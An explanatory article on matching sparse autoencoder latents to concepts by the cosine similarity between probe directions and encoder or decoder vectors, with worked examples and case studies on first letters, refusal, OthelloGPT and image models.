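# Matching sparse dictionary latents to concepts by cosine similarity with probe directions

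## What is being compared when a latent is matched to a probe?

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions for decomposing a neural network's activations. Researchers usually train one as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), hoping that each entry, or latent, will correspond to something a person could name, such as a language or the first letter of a word. But the entries come without labels, and there may be tens of thousands of them. One common way to find out whether the dictionary contains a particular concept is to get a direction for the concept separately, from labeled examples, and then search for a latent that points the same way.

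### Activations and dictionaries

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activation. A list of three numbers is a point in ordinary space, or an arrow from the origin to that point; a list of two thousand is the same thing in a space nobody can picture. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts are directions in this space. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give the form that SAE research commonly assumes:

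x = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the direction of concept i, and fᵢ is the amount of that concept present (never below zero). "Sparse" means that only a few of the fᵢ are above zero at any moment. The hypothesis is usually paired with a second assumption, that a network has far more concepts than dimensions. Just as three-dimensional space has room for only three mutually perpendicular directions, a network with more concepts than dimensions must let some of their directions overlap, so a reading along one of them picks up a little of the others.

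Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that many concepts are manifolds, curved shapes with a few dimensions, rather than single directions. In DINOv3, an image model, the concepts they recovered typically took up two to four dimensions. On synthetic data built partly from such shapes, a standard SAE split each shape across several latents. The best single match in that dictionary would therefore capture at most part of a shape.

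An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions from activations alone, without labels. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write it as two equations:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation a into f, a list with one number for each latent. The function σ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so most latents are zero for any given input. The decoder then uses the nonzero latents to build â, an approximation of a. Training rewards a close approximation and few active latents.

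Each latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which is row i of W_enc, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which is column i of W_dec. Its activation is fᵢ = σ(eᵢ·a + bᵢ), and it adds fᵢdᵢ to the reconstructed activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that eᵢ controls when the latent is active, while dᵢ is the direction it writes. The two equations don't require eᵢ and dᵢ to be parallel.

(A warning about vocabulary: much of the literature uses "feature" both for a concept in the network and for a unit of the SAE. Chanin and colleagues keep "feature" for the concept and "latent" for the unit, which may or may not represent it. If the two were the same thing by definition, there would be nothing to match.)

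### Probe directions

A linear probe is trained on labelled examples. To study deception, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, took 306 true facts and cut the last five words off each, so that it could still end in a truth or a lie. They gave each truncated fact to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once after an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. They read activations only from the words of the fact, which are identical in both versions. This gives two sets of activations, one with the concept and one without it, and a probe is a direction in activation space that separates them.

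There are two common ways to get one. The difference-of-means direction is the mean of the activations with the concept minus the mean of those without it:

p = μ⁺ − μ⁻

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced mass-mean probing, which takes only one subtraction, as an optimization-free alternative to the older method of fitting a classifier probe. Logistic regression fits such a probe by seeking a weight vector w and an offset c such that, as nearly as the data allow, w·a + c is positive for activations a with the concept and negative for the rest. The points where w·a + c equals zero form a flat boundary. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and serves as the probe direction.

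Bajwa and Poesio stress that difference-of-means and logistic regression probes both score a new activation by projecting it onto a direction, and differ only in how they compute that direction. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the difference of means depends only on the centers of the two clouds of activations, while logistic regression uses every training point and can separate the clouds better when the line between their centers separates them poorly.

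Either recipe returns a vector whatever data it is given. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields one. So a probe has to be tested on examples it was not trained on, often by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) takes the vector as the concept's direction only when the probe is effective, and then only up to a sign.

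### The score and the procedure

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors u and v point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing their dot product by the lengths ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ removes any effect of size.

1. Train a probe for the concept and check that it works on held-out examples.
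2. Compute the cosine between the probe direction and one vector of every latent, either the encoder vector or the decoder vector.
3. Take the latent with the highest cosine.
4. Count the concept as present if that cosine reaches a chosen threshold τ.
5. Repeat for every concept on a list and report the share that passed.

Suppose a layer has only three neurons. Averaged over examples with the concept, its activation is (3, 2, 2); averaged over examples without it, (1, 0, 1). The difference of means is p = (2, 2, 1), which has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The dictionary has two latents, A and B, and all four of their vectors also have length 3. (SAE researchers conventionally scale decoder vectors to length 1, which would leave every cosine unchanged.) For the encoder vector of A, the dot product with p is 2·2 + 2·2 + (−1)·1 = 7, so the cosine is 7/9, or 0.78. The rest go the same way:

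| Latent | Encoder vector | Cosine with p | Decoder vector | Cosine with p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, −1) | 0.78 | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 |
| B | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | (2, −1, 2) | 0.44 |

Someone who compares encoder vectors with the probe picks latent B, while someone who compares decoder vectors picks latent A. Each chosen vector is about 27 degrees from the probe, a cosine similarity of about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.8, both people report that the dictionary contains the concept, but they name different latents. With a threshold of 0.9, both report that the dictionary does not contain it.

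The cosine calculation does not use the biases. If B had an encoder bias of −100, it would stay at zero on any activation of ordinary size, but its cosines would not change. Large cosines are also rarer than the example suggests, because two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

The share in step 5 is the dictionary's concept coverage. For a list of C concepts with probe directions p₁ to p_C, and with vⱼ standing for whichever vector of latent j the researcher has chosen,

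coverage(τ) = (number of concepts c for which maxⱼ cos(vⱼ, p_c) ≥ τ) / C

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a count of the same form, with AUROC in place of the cosine, to measure how many classes on a set of land maps have at least one matching unit. With cosine similarity too, the maximum must be taken over latents for each concept. Crediting each latent with only its best concept would cap the count at the number of latents, which would unfairly handicap a small representation against a large dictionary. Coverage also needs a baseline, because a high figure can look like a success for the SAE even when the raw embedding does better. At a threshold of 0.60, the SAE variants covered between 111 and 146 of the 159 classes, while the raw embedding covered 151.

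### Where the method came from

Signal-processing researchers scored learned dictionaries by angle before SAEs existed. They tested dictionary-learning algorithms by generating signals from a known dictionary and counting how many of its directions the algorithm recovered. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* applied the idea to SAEs. The team at Conjecture, an AI research company, drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, mixed a few at a time into artificial activations, and trained an SAE on them. For each true direction, they took the highest cosine with any entry of the learned dictionary, then averaged these maxima into a "mean max cosine similarity". Taking the maximum is necessary because an SAE can learn the right directions in a different order. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered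 the true directions almost completely.

Researchers still score toy models this way, and the cosines can also show when a latent mixes concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) plots the cosine similarities between decoder directions and the true concept directions. It finds that when one concept tends to occur with others, the latents for those others take on a component of its direction. This mixing does not occur when the concepts are uncorrelated.

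The true directions in a real language model are unknown, so Conjecture compared dictionaries of different sizes with each other, reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. A follow-up post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, found that the resulting scores for dictionaries trained on a 128-dimensional layer clustered around 1 and around 0.3. The scores in the lower cluster were nearly indistinguishable from those of random vectors, since the best of 8,192 unrelated candidates will reach about 0.3 in a space of that size. A score near 1 is decent evidence that a latent is reproducible, but it doesn't show what the latent means.

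A probe direction gets its meaning from the person who chose the concept and labeled the examples. It replaces the true direction that synthetic data would have provided, which makes the comparison weaker. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the same distinction. With synthetic data, researchers can compare a dictionary with the one that generated the data, while with language models they have to validate the interpretation they propose.

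The probe half of the method comes from computer vision. Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on pictures of a concept from its activations on random pictures. They took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and called it a concept activation vector. They also sorted pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and this vector. When they ranked images of stripes against a vector for the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Matching latents to probes uses the same arithmetic, but with dictionary entries in place of activations.

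### What the score leaves open

The method is appealing mostly because it takes little computation. Once the probes exist, the search needs only the dictionary's weights. Chanin and colleagues trained 26 logistic-regression probes on the language model Gemma-2-2B, one for each possible first letter of a word, and for each letter took the latent whose encoder vector had the highest cosine with the probe. They wanted only the best candidate for each letter, so here they stopped at step 3 and set no threshold. A dictionary of 16,000 latents requires about 416,000 cosines, which can be computed in one matrix multiplication. They also tried choosing latents by fitting a sparse classifier to the latents' activations. The results were nearly identical, and they kept the cosine because it was simpler and took less computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) matches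 latents across two dictionaries by decoder cosine, partly because this takes less computation, and reports that the cosine correlated highly with a comparison of the latents' activations in the range that mattered for its experiments.

Latents can also be matched to concepts by running labeled data through the dictionary and checking when each latent is active, though this takes more work than computing a cosine. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) does this for image models, scoring each latent against human annotations by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. This is closer to what most people would mean by a latent "detecting" a concept, but chance affects these scores too. The scores of untrained SAEs rise with dictionary size because more latents produce more accidental matches. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in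 *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, note that comparing two latents' decoder vectors requires no activation statistics or interventions, and so does not test whether the latents are active on the same tokens. Comparing a latent with a probe by cosine similarity likewise does not test when the latent is active.

Cosine similarity can also be computed between any two vectors, so the user must make three decisions. One is whether to compare the probe direction with the latent's encoder vector or its decoder vector. Chanin and colleagues used encoder vectors to select their latents and plotted cosines for decoder vectors in the same paper. The better choice depends on whether the probe direction is a filter (a direction for reading out a signal) or a pattern (the direction in which activations move when the signal changes).

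Another decision is which probe to use, because two equally accurate probes can point in different directions. Konz and colleagues found that different probes for the same concept and layer typically reached similar accuracy, and they chose not to compare those probes by vector similarity.

Every coverage figure also depends on the similarity threshold, which has no agreed value. In the three-neuron example, the dictionary counts as containing the concept at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

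## What have studies found by matching latents to probe directions?

Most published results come from small models, and researchers often computed the cosines while studying something else. The most detailed case concerns spelling.

### First letters

Whether a word starts with S is a good test concept because the labels are unambiguous. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few solved examples (tartan, T; mirth, M) followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. They trained 26 probes, one for each letter, on 80% of the words and tested them on the rest. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, and had roughly 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

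For each letter, one or two latents had a much higher cosine with the probe than the rest. Some latent will always have the highest cosine, but a clear outlier is less likely to have come first among 16,000 candidates by chance. According to Chanin and colleagues, this gap also explains why a sparse classifier gave them nearly the same results as the cosine, since any reasonable method will probably find a latent that is obviously aligned with the probe.

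A latent can be the clear best match for a letter's probe and still detect that letter poorly. No SAE's winning latents matched the F1 of the probes. Their errors depended on L0, the average number of latents active at once. In dictionaries with a low L0, the winning latents were usually right when they were active but missed many words. With a high L0, they missed few words but were often wrong when active. Averaged over letters, F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as optimal settings, since the best L0 differs from letter to letter.

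The chosen latents affect the model's answers, at least for some words. In one experiment, Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and gave the latent for a different letter its usual activation. With the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, the model's answers shifted substantially toward the new letter on average, but the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

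Part of the gap between latents and probes may come from how SAEs are built. In a standard SAE, a latent's activation depends on the dot product of its encoder vector with the network's activation, so a longer activation gets a higher score at the same angle. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tests encoders that instead use the cosine similarity between these two vectors, without involving a probe direction. The experiments used Qwen3-8B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents. On eight datasets that test how well a single latent can classify a concept, the average score rose from 0.667 to 0.808 for one variant and 0.813 for another. The new SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as the standard one.

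### Concepts spread over several latents

A dictionary may split a concept across several latents, even when a probe represents it with a single direction. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found two latents whose encoder vectors aligned with the "starts with L" probe. One was active on words beginning with a lowercase "l" and the other on words beginning with a capital "L". A classifier using both latents had an F1 about 0.08 higher than a classifier using only one.

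Suppose the two latents in such a split have perpendicular vectors and the probe points halfway between them. Each latent then has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the probe. If a concept has n equal and perpendicular parts, each part has a cosine of 1/√n, so with five parts, each cosine would be about 0.45. A dictionary can therefore represent a concept well across several latents even when each has only a modest cosine with the probe. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem because the pieces are easy to identify.

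They were more worried about a case involving the word "short". In one dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seems to detect words starting with S. Its F1 is 0.81, and it stands out clearly in a plot of decoder cosines with the "starts with S" probe. But it stays at zero on "short", a word that the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085 is active instead. It responds to variants of that one word ("short", "SHORT" and so on), and its decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe.

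That cosine is very small. If the latents were random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the highest cosine with the probe direction among 16,000 of them would be about 0.08. Someone searching for "starts with S" by cosine would choose latent 6510 and miss 1085.

The cosine leaves out how active a latent is. When latent i has activation fᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ of length 1, the amount of the probe direction p that it adds to the reconstruction is

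contribution = fᵢ · cos(dᵢ, p)

Latent 1085 adds about as much of the probe direction on "short" as latent 6510 adds on other S words. Its cosine with the probe direction is about 0.12, a fifth of 6510's, which is around 0.6. But 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as 6510 is on other S words (6510 is inactive on "short" itself). If 6510 has an activation of 1 on an ordinary S word, it contributes 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and 1085 contributes 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 on "short".

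This overlap might have been irrelevant, so Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses it. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from 1085's decoder vector and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The removed component carried essentially all of the spelling information, although its cosine of 0.12 means it made up only about 1.4% of the decoder vector's squared length.

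Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent for "short" has absorbed the general concept "starts with S", and the general latent unexpectedly does not activate on that word. They reproduced it in a toy model in which one concept never occurs without another. In real dictionaries, most of the absorbing latents they detected had a cosine of about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so they set the cutoff in their detection method at only 0.025. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their rates are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the main latents were completely inactive and a single other latent had a dominant effect.

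This case is a problem for measuring concept coverage. At a threshold of 0.5, the dictionary counts as containing "starts with S", even though the matching latent misses the word "short". Raising or lowering the threshold doesn't help. Measuring contributions on real words would help, and Chanin and colleagues describe a version of their method that does this by dividing a latent's contribution along the probe direction by the projection of the whole activation onto the probe.

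### Refusal

First letters are everywhere in text, so an SAE has many chances to learn them. In 2024 a group of researchers studied a rarer concept, the refusal of harmful requests, in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They computed a difference of means from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using activations from a middle layer at the last position of each instruction. They then trained two SAEs on activations from the same layer, one using the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings.

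The best latent in the chat-trained dictionary had a much higher cosine with the refusal direction than any latent in the web-trained one. (The researchers presumably compared the decoder vector, which they used as a latent's direction elsewhere in the study.) They also trained a pair of SAEs on the base model, Qwen without chat training, and kept the refusal direction from the chat model. The training text mattered more than the model for this concept, since the base-model SAE trained on chat data still contained a closer match than the chat-model SAE trained on web text. According to the researchers, this is because requests likely to be refused are rare on the web, so devoting one of about 32,000 latents to them does little to improve reconstruction.

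This complicates any claim that a concept is absent from a model because its SAE has no match. Here the same layer of the same network gave a good match or a poor one depending on what the SAE had read. (The researchers trained only one SAE on each dataset, so luck in training may account for some of the difference.)

The two dictionaries also differ in whether a second measure picks out the same latent as cosine similarity. The researchers ranked latents by how much more active they were, on average, on harmful requests than on harmless ones. In the chat-trained dictionary, the top latent on this measure was also the one closest to the refusal direction. It is active mainly on the formatting markers at the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse. In the web-trained dictionary, the two measures picked out different latents. The latent closest to the refusal direction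 seems to detect references to harm and is highly active on words like "bomb". The latent with the largest difference in activation is often active at the end of an assistant's reply and has no obvious connection with refusal. So the agreement that Chanin and colleagues found for first letters may hold only where a dictionary has a latent that cleanly represents the concept.

Even a clean latent need not have a cosine near 1, because the refusal direction is a contrast. In the chat-trained dictionary, the three largest differences in average activation were 1.55, 0.92 and −0.79. The first two belong to latents for harmful requests and the third to a latent for harmless ones. Suppose these three decoder vectors were perpendicular and made up the whole direction. The top latent's cosine with it would be

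1.55 / √(1.55² + 0.92² + 0.79²) ≈ 0.79

The value 0.79 is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real decoder vectors overlap and many more latents contribute. It shows that a latent can be exactly the one the researcher was looking for and still fall below a threshold of 0.8.

The researchers also asked how many latents it takes to rebuild the refusal direction. They took the k latents with the largest differences in activation, fitted new weights to their decoder vectors by linear regression, and measured the remaining squared error as a share of the direction's squared length. For a single decoder vector d, the smallest possible error is

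1 − cos²(d, p)

With one latent, this test is equivalent to the cosine, and a cosine of 0.6 leaves an error of 0.64. With more latents, it measures how well a group of them together matches the probe direction. It took more than 32 latents from the web-trained dictionary to do better than one from the chat-trained dictionary.

### Othello

Researchers can take a list of concepts from a board game instead of choosing one by hand. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained to predict legal moves from transcripts of Othello games. It is never given the board as input, but linear probes can read from its activations whether each square is empty, holds a piece of the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece. In early 2024 a researcher used OthelloGPT to test how many of these concepts an SAE would find.

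An Othello board has 64 squares, each with three possible states, which gives 192 concepts. For each concept, the probe direction was the classifier's weight vector for that state minus the average of its vectors for the other two. 180 of these directions had an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 were for the four central squares, which start the game occupied. The SAE had 1,024 latents, but only 9 of the 180 concepts had a latent with an AUROC above 0.9, and all 9 concerned whether a square was empty. After suggestions from readers, the researcher tried earlier layers and an SAE with separate encoder and decoder vectors, which raised the count to 33. Another team, using a more accurate version of OthelloGPT, reported results very similar to the original ones.

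These counts come from AUROC, so they measure whether a latent detects a concept, not whether its vector points along the probe. The researcher also computed the highest cosine between each of the 192 probe directions and any latent. The latents did better on this measure, coming relatively close to the probe directions without matching them exactly. The researcher argued that a cosine of 0.6 is enough for a latent to be a nearly perfect classifier. That may be so, but a cosine that high evidently doesn't guarantee a good classifier, since most squares had none.

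One latent that aligned well with a probe but classified no square well suggests how this can happen. The researcher found that squares F2 to F6 were all white on the boards where the latent was most active, so it detected a run of five pieces. If the directions for the five squares are perpendicular and equal in length, a latent pointing along their sum has a cosine of 0.45 with each. It would be a fairly good match for all five probes, yet inactive on most boards where a given one of those squares is white.

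The main objection to the experiment was that there may have been no reason to expect latents to match the squares. OthelloGPT's task is to predict legal moves, and apart from "this square is a legal move", there is no particular reason for its features to classify the board as a probe does. The sparsity penalty makes a match even less likely. Even if the model has a direction for A, an SAE may do better with one latent for "A and B" and another for "A and not B", because then only one latent has to be active when A and B are both present, instead of two. The researcher accepted that people can't choose a model's concepts, but thought this was a reason to worry. A model might use a set of concepts that people understand alongside others they don't, and an SAE could return many interpretable latents while missing that set.

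If the objection is right, combinations of latents should recover the board better than single latents do. A later project on chess and Othello models selected every latent that was at least 95% precise for the state of some square, however many cases it missed, and pooled these latents to rebuild the boards of unseen games. When one latent in the chess model was active, a white knight stood on f3 98% of the time. When its activation exceeded half its maximum, a black bishop also stood on g4 98% of the time, which is the sort of combination the objection predicts. The pooled latents rebuilt far more of the board than latents from SAEs trained on randomly initialized models. They still did worse than linear probes, so combinations account for some of the missing concepts but apparently not all.

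Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compared probes and SAEs across all eight layers of OthelloGPT. Probe accuracy rose with depth. For the SAEs, they trained ten at each layer from different random seeds, took the top 50 latents with an AUROC above 0.7 from each, and counted how many of these latents classified each square. In layer 1 the counts were highest at the corners and edges, and by layers 2 and 4 the central squares featured more. Their maps for the probes looked much more scattered, and they conclude that SAEs reveal structure that probes miss.

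That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because the two sets of maps measure different things. The latent maps show how well latents classify squares, while for the probe maps Du and colleagues counted the network's own neurons whose weights had a cosine above 0.2 with a probe direction. They never took the cosine between a latent and a probe. Their result on stability, meaning whether a piece can still be flipped later in the game, is a better reason to look at latents. Latents that predicted stability were most common in layers 2 to 4, although the pattern varied between training runs, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that these latents may instead be detecting simpler arrangements at edges and corners.

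The gap between probes and single latents has also been found in physics. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicts errors in the reconstructed direction of a neutrino with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passes the study's validation tests for the same property. This isn't very surprising, since the probe is trained on labels and can combine all 256 dimensions of the representation. But it means that a highly accurate probe doesn't guarantee a matching latent.

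### Images

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, compared latents with concept directions in a vision transformer that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The SAE had tied weights, so each latent used the same vector for encoding and decoding. Each concept direction described the difference between two categories, such as automobile and horse. Walker obtained these directions both by training a linear classifier, as Kim and colleagues had done, and by computing concept boundary vectors. To compute a concept boundary vector, Walker found pairs of activations, one from each category, that lie opposite each other across the boundary between the categories. Walker then scaled the difference within each pair to length 1 and looked for the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences.

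The cosines between these directions and the latents were all relatively small. They rose through the layers, and at the two later layers Walker examined, 6 and 11, they were higher for boundary vectors than for classifier probes. Even so, the images that most activated the closest latents showed features of the target category, unlike the images that most activated randomly chosen latents.

Walker suggests that ordinary cosine similarity may be the wrong measure for this space. A simpler possibility is that the cosines are limited because the probe direction contrasts two categories. If the directions for "horse" and "automobile" are perpendicular and equally long, the direction from "automobile" to "horse" has a cosine of 0.71 with "horse" and −0.71 with "automobile". A dictionary with a perfect latent for each category would still score no higher than 0.71, unless it also had a latent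 for the contrast. This limit can't explain very low cosines.

Fel and colleagues, whose work on curved concepts appeared earlier, measure something they call cosine probe recovery. Their dictionaries group latents into blocks, each of which spans a small region of several dimensions. They trained linear probes on DINOv3 activations to classify images, label the parts of a scene and estimate depth. For each probe direction, they found the best-aligned block, projected the direction onto the space that the block's decoder vectors span, and took the cosine between the direction and its projection. If P is the projection, the score is

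cos(p, Pp) = ‖Pp‖ / ‖p‖

With one latent per block, this score is the ordinary cosine between the probe and its closest latent, ignoring the sign. Larger blocks make high scores easier to reach. For example, suppose the probe direction is (2, 2, 1), as in the three-neuron example, and the dictionary's vectors lie along the three axes. No single latent has a cosine above 2/3, or 0.67. The probe's projection onto a block of the first two latents is (2, 2, 0), which gives a score of √8/3, or 0.94. A block of all three latents scores 1.

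The last figure illustrates a problem with measuring how well a whole dictionary reconstructs a probe. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can usually reconstruct any direction exactly if all its latents can be used with positive or negative weights, so success means little without a limit on how many are used. Fel and colleagues limit the reconstruction to one block and compare the probes' scores with those of random directions and real activations. When presenting the results, however, they describe the test differently, saying that they treat each probe as an activation and check how well the SAE reconstructs it. That test also depends on which latents the encoder activates. If a block contains several latents, neither version shows whether any single latent matches the probe.

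Fel and colleagues also tested blocks as detectors by finding the single block that best detected each of the thousand ImageNet classes. Blocks with several dimensions had a higher F1 than the latents of an ordinary SAE at every level of sparsity, and the advantage grew with block size. Some of this may reflect a better fit to the concepts. But they also used the labels to choose the best direction within each block, which again favors larger blocks because they offer more directions to choose from.

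### Comparing the cosines

All the studies that compute a latent-to-probe cosine look for the closest match to a supervised direction, and none calculates concept coverage from a cosine threshold. Otherwise, they differ on nearly every choice that affects the cosine.

| Concepts | Vector compared | Probe direction | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letters, Gemma-2-2B | Encoder to choose latents, decoder in the plots | Logistic regression, one letter against the rest | About 0.6 for the main S latent, 0.12 for the "short" latent |
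| Refusal, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Presumably decoder | Difference of means, harmful minus harmless | Much higher after training on chat data |
| Board squares, OthelloGPT | Shared encoder and decoder vector | Classifier weights, one state minus the average of two | Fairly close, not exact |
| Image categories, vision transformer | Shared encoder and decoder vector | Linear classifier or boundary vector, one category against another | Small, rising through the layers |
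| Image tasks, DINOv3 | Span of a block of decoder vectors | Linear probes | Depend on the size of the block |

A cosine of 0.6 doesn't mean the same thing in every row. "Starts with S" against all other letters is a different sort of contrast from "horse" against "automobile", so the highest cosine a single latent can reach is different. The cosine expected by chance also varies. The best of 1,024 random vectors in OthelloGPT's 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.14 with a given probe, compared with 0.08 for Gemma's much larger dictionary in its much larger space. Encoder and decoder cosines aren't interchangeable either, as the three-neuron example showed.

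A moderate cosine is hard to interpret even when both vectors are of the same kind and come from the same network. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matches latents across three training runs by decoder cosine. A latent for animal nouns has a cosine of 0.97 with its counterparts in the other two runs. Another latent has cosines of only 0.65 and 0.79, yet the passages that activate it most show the same pattern in all three runs. In contrast, the Othello latent for five white pieces in a row has a vector close to the probe's but a quite different pattern of activation.

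## Should a probe be compared with the encoder vector or the decoder vector?

Chanin and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes and compared them with encoder vectors. The refusal researchers computed a difference of means and, it seems, compared it with decoder vectors. Both choices fit the rule, from research on brain recordings, that the best direction for reading a signal out of data usually differs from the direction in which the signal moves the data.

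### Filters and patterns

Researchers can fit a linear classifier to readings from a brain scanner's many sensors, just as they fit a probe to a model's activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), considered when the results of such methods can be used to draw conclusions about the brain itself. A classifier's weights work well for the designer of a brain-computer interface, who only needs to read a mental process accurately. But they can mislead a surgeon who needs to know where the process originates in order to decide where to remove tissue.

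Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a case with two sensors. One records a signal s plus some interference d, and the other records the interference alone:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers s exactly, so the ideal weights are (1, −1). The two weights are the same size, even though the second sensor picks up no signal at all. It gets a weight only because it helps to clean up the first. (Gjølbye and colleagues mention a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and also relies on a noise reading from an unaffected region. Anyone who read its weights as a map of the disease would mark both.)

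The weights (1, −1) are a filter, a direction for reading out a signal while cancelling others. The pattern is the direction the data move when the signal changes. Here the pattern is (1, 0), because raising s by 1 raises the first reading by 1 and does not change the second.

The covariance matrix of the data, Σ, converts a filter into its pattern. Suppose a filter w gives the readout ŝ = w·x. Entry i of the vector Σw is

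cov(xᵢ, x₁)w₁ + cov(xᵢ, x₂)w₂ + … = cov(xᵢ, ŝ)

This is the covariance between coordinate i and the readout. Dividing it by the variance of the readout gives the slope of a regression line, that is, how far coordinate i moves on average when the readout rises by 1. Doing this for every coordinate gives the whole pattern:

pattern = Σw / var(ŝ)

The division only changes the pattern's length, which doesn't affect a cosine, so the pattern is proportional to Σw. In the two-sensor case, if s and d each have a variance of 1, Σ is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives the expected pattern, (1, 0). Brain-imaging researchers now apply this conversion before they interpret a classifier. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for instance, applies it to the weights of support vector machines.

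The same relation links the two common kinds of probe. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two clouds of points with the same covariance, uses the filter

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations with and without the concept. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives

Σw = μ⁺ − μ⁻

So the pattern that belongs to this filter is the difference of means. (Strictly, Σ is now the covariance within each cloud, whereas the regression used the covariance of all the data together. The two differ only by a term along μ⁺ − μ⁻, so multiplying this particular w by either one gives the same direction.)

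With enough examples, logistic regression approaches the same direction as linear discriminant analysis if each class's activations are Gaussian and the classes have equal covariance. A classifier probe is therefore a filter, meaning a direction used to read the concept from the activations, while a difference-of-means direction is a pattern, meaning the direction in which activations shift when the concept is present.

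A latent's encoder vector is like a filter applied to the activation, and its decoder vector is like a pattern, giving the direction in which the latent moves the reconstruction. If the analogy holds, a classifier probe should resemble an encoder vector, and a difference of means should resemble a decoder vector.

(The vocabulary can cause trouble here. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, also assign two directions to each concept, but they call the filter the "decoding direction" and the pattern the "encoding direction", since in their account a network encodes a concept by writing it and decodes it by reading it. An SAE's encoder vector corresponds to their decoding direction.)

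### A two-dimensional example

*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) uses a toy case with the same geometry as the two sensors. The signal moves the data along (1, 0), and a distractor (variation unrelated to the signal) moves them along (1, 1). The filter must be perpendicular to the distractor to cancel it, so the filter points along (1, −1).

The filter has to rotate when the distractor rotates, but if only the signal's direction changes, the filter stays on the same line and may just need a new length or sign. Suppose the signal moves the data along (2, 1) rather than (1, 0). The filter (1, −1) still recovers it exactly, because 2 − 1 = 1, but the cosine between filter and signal falls from 0.71 to 0.32. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the filter's direction, and that the signal's direction cannot be inferred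 from the filter alone.

Real activations also contain variation that no filter can cancel. Let the distractor have a variance of 1, and add independent noise with a variance of 0.25 to each axis. The covariance within each class is then

Σ = [[1.25, 1], [1, 1.25]]

and the difference of means is (1, 0). The discriminant filter is

Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1.25, −1) / 0.5625

which points along (1.25, −1). The extra noise has pulled it a little way back toward the signal, because a filter that leans on the second axis also picks up that axis's noise. Its cosine with the difference of means is

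1.25 / √(1.25² + 1²) ≈ 0.78

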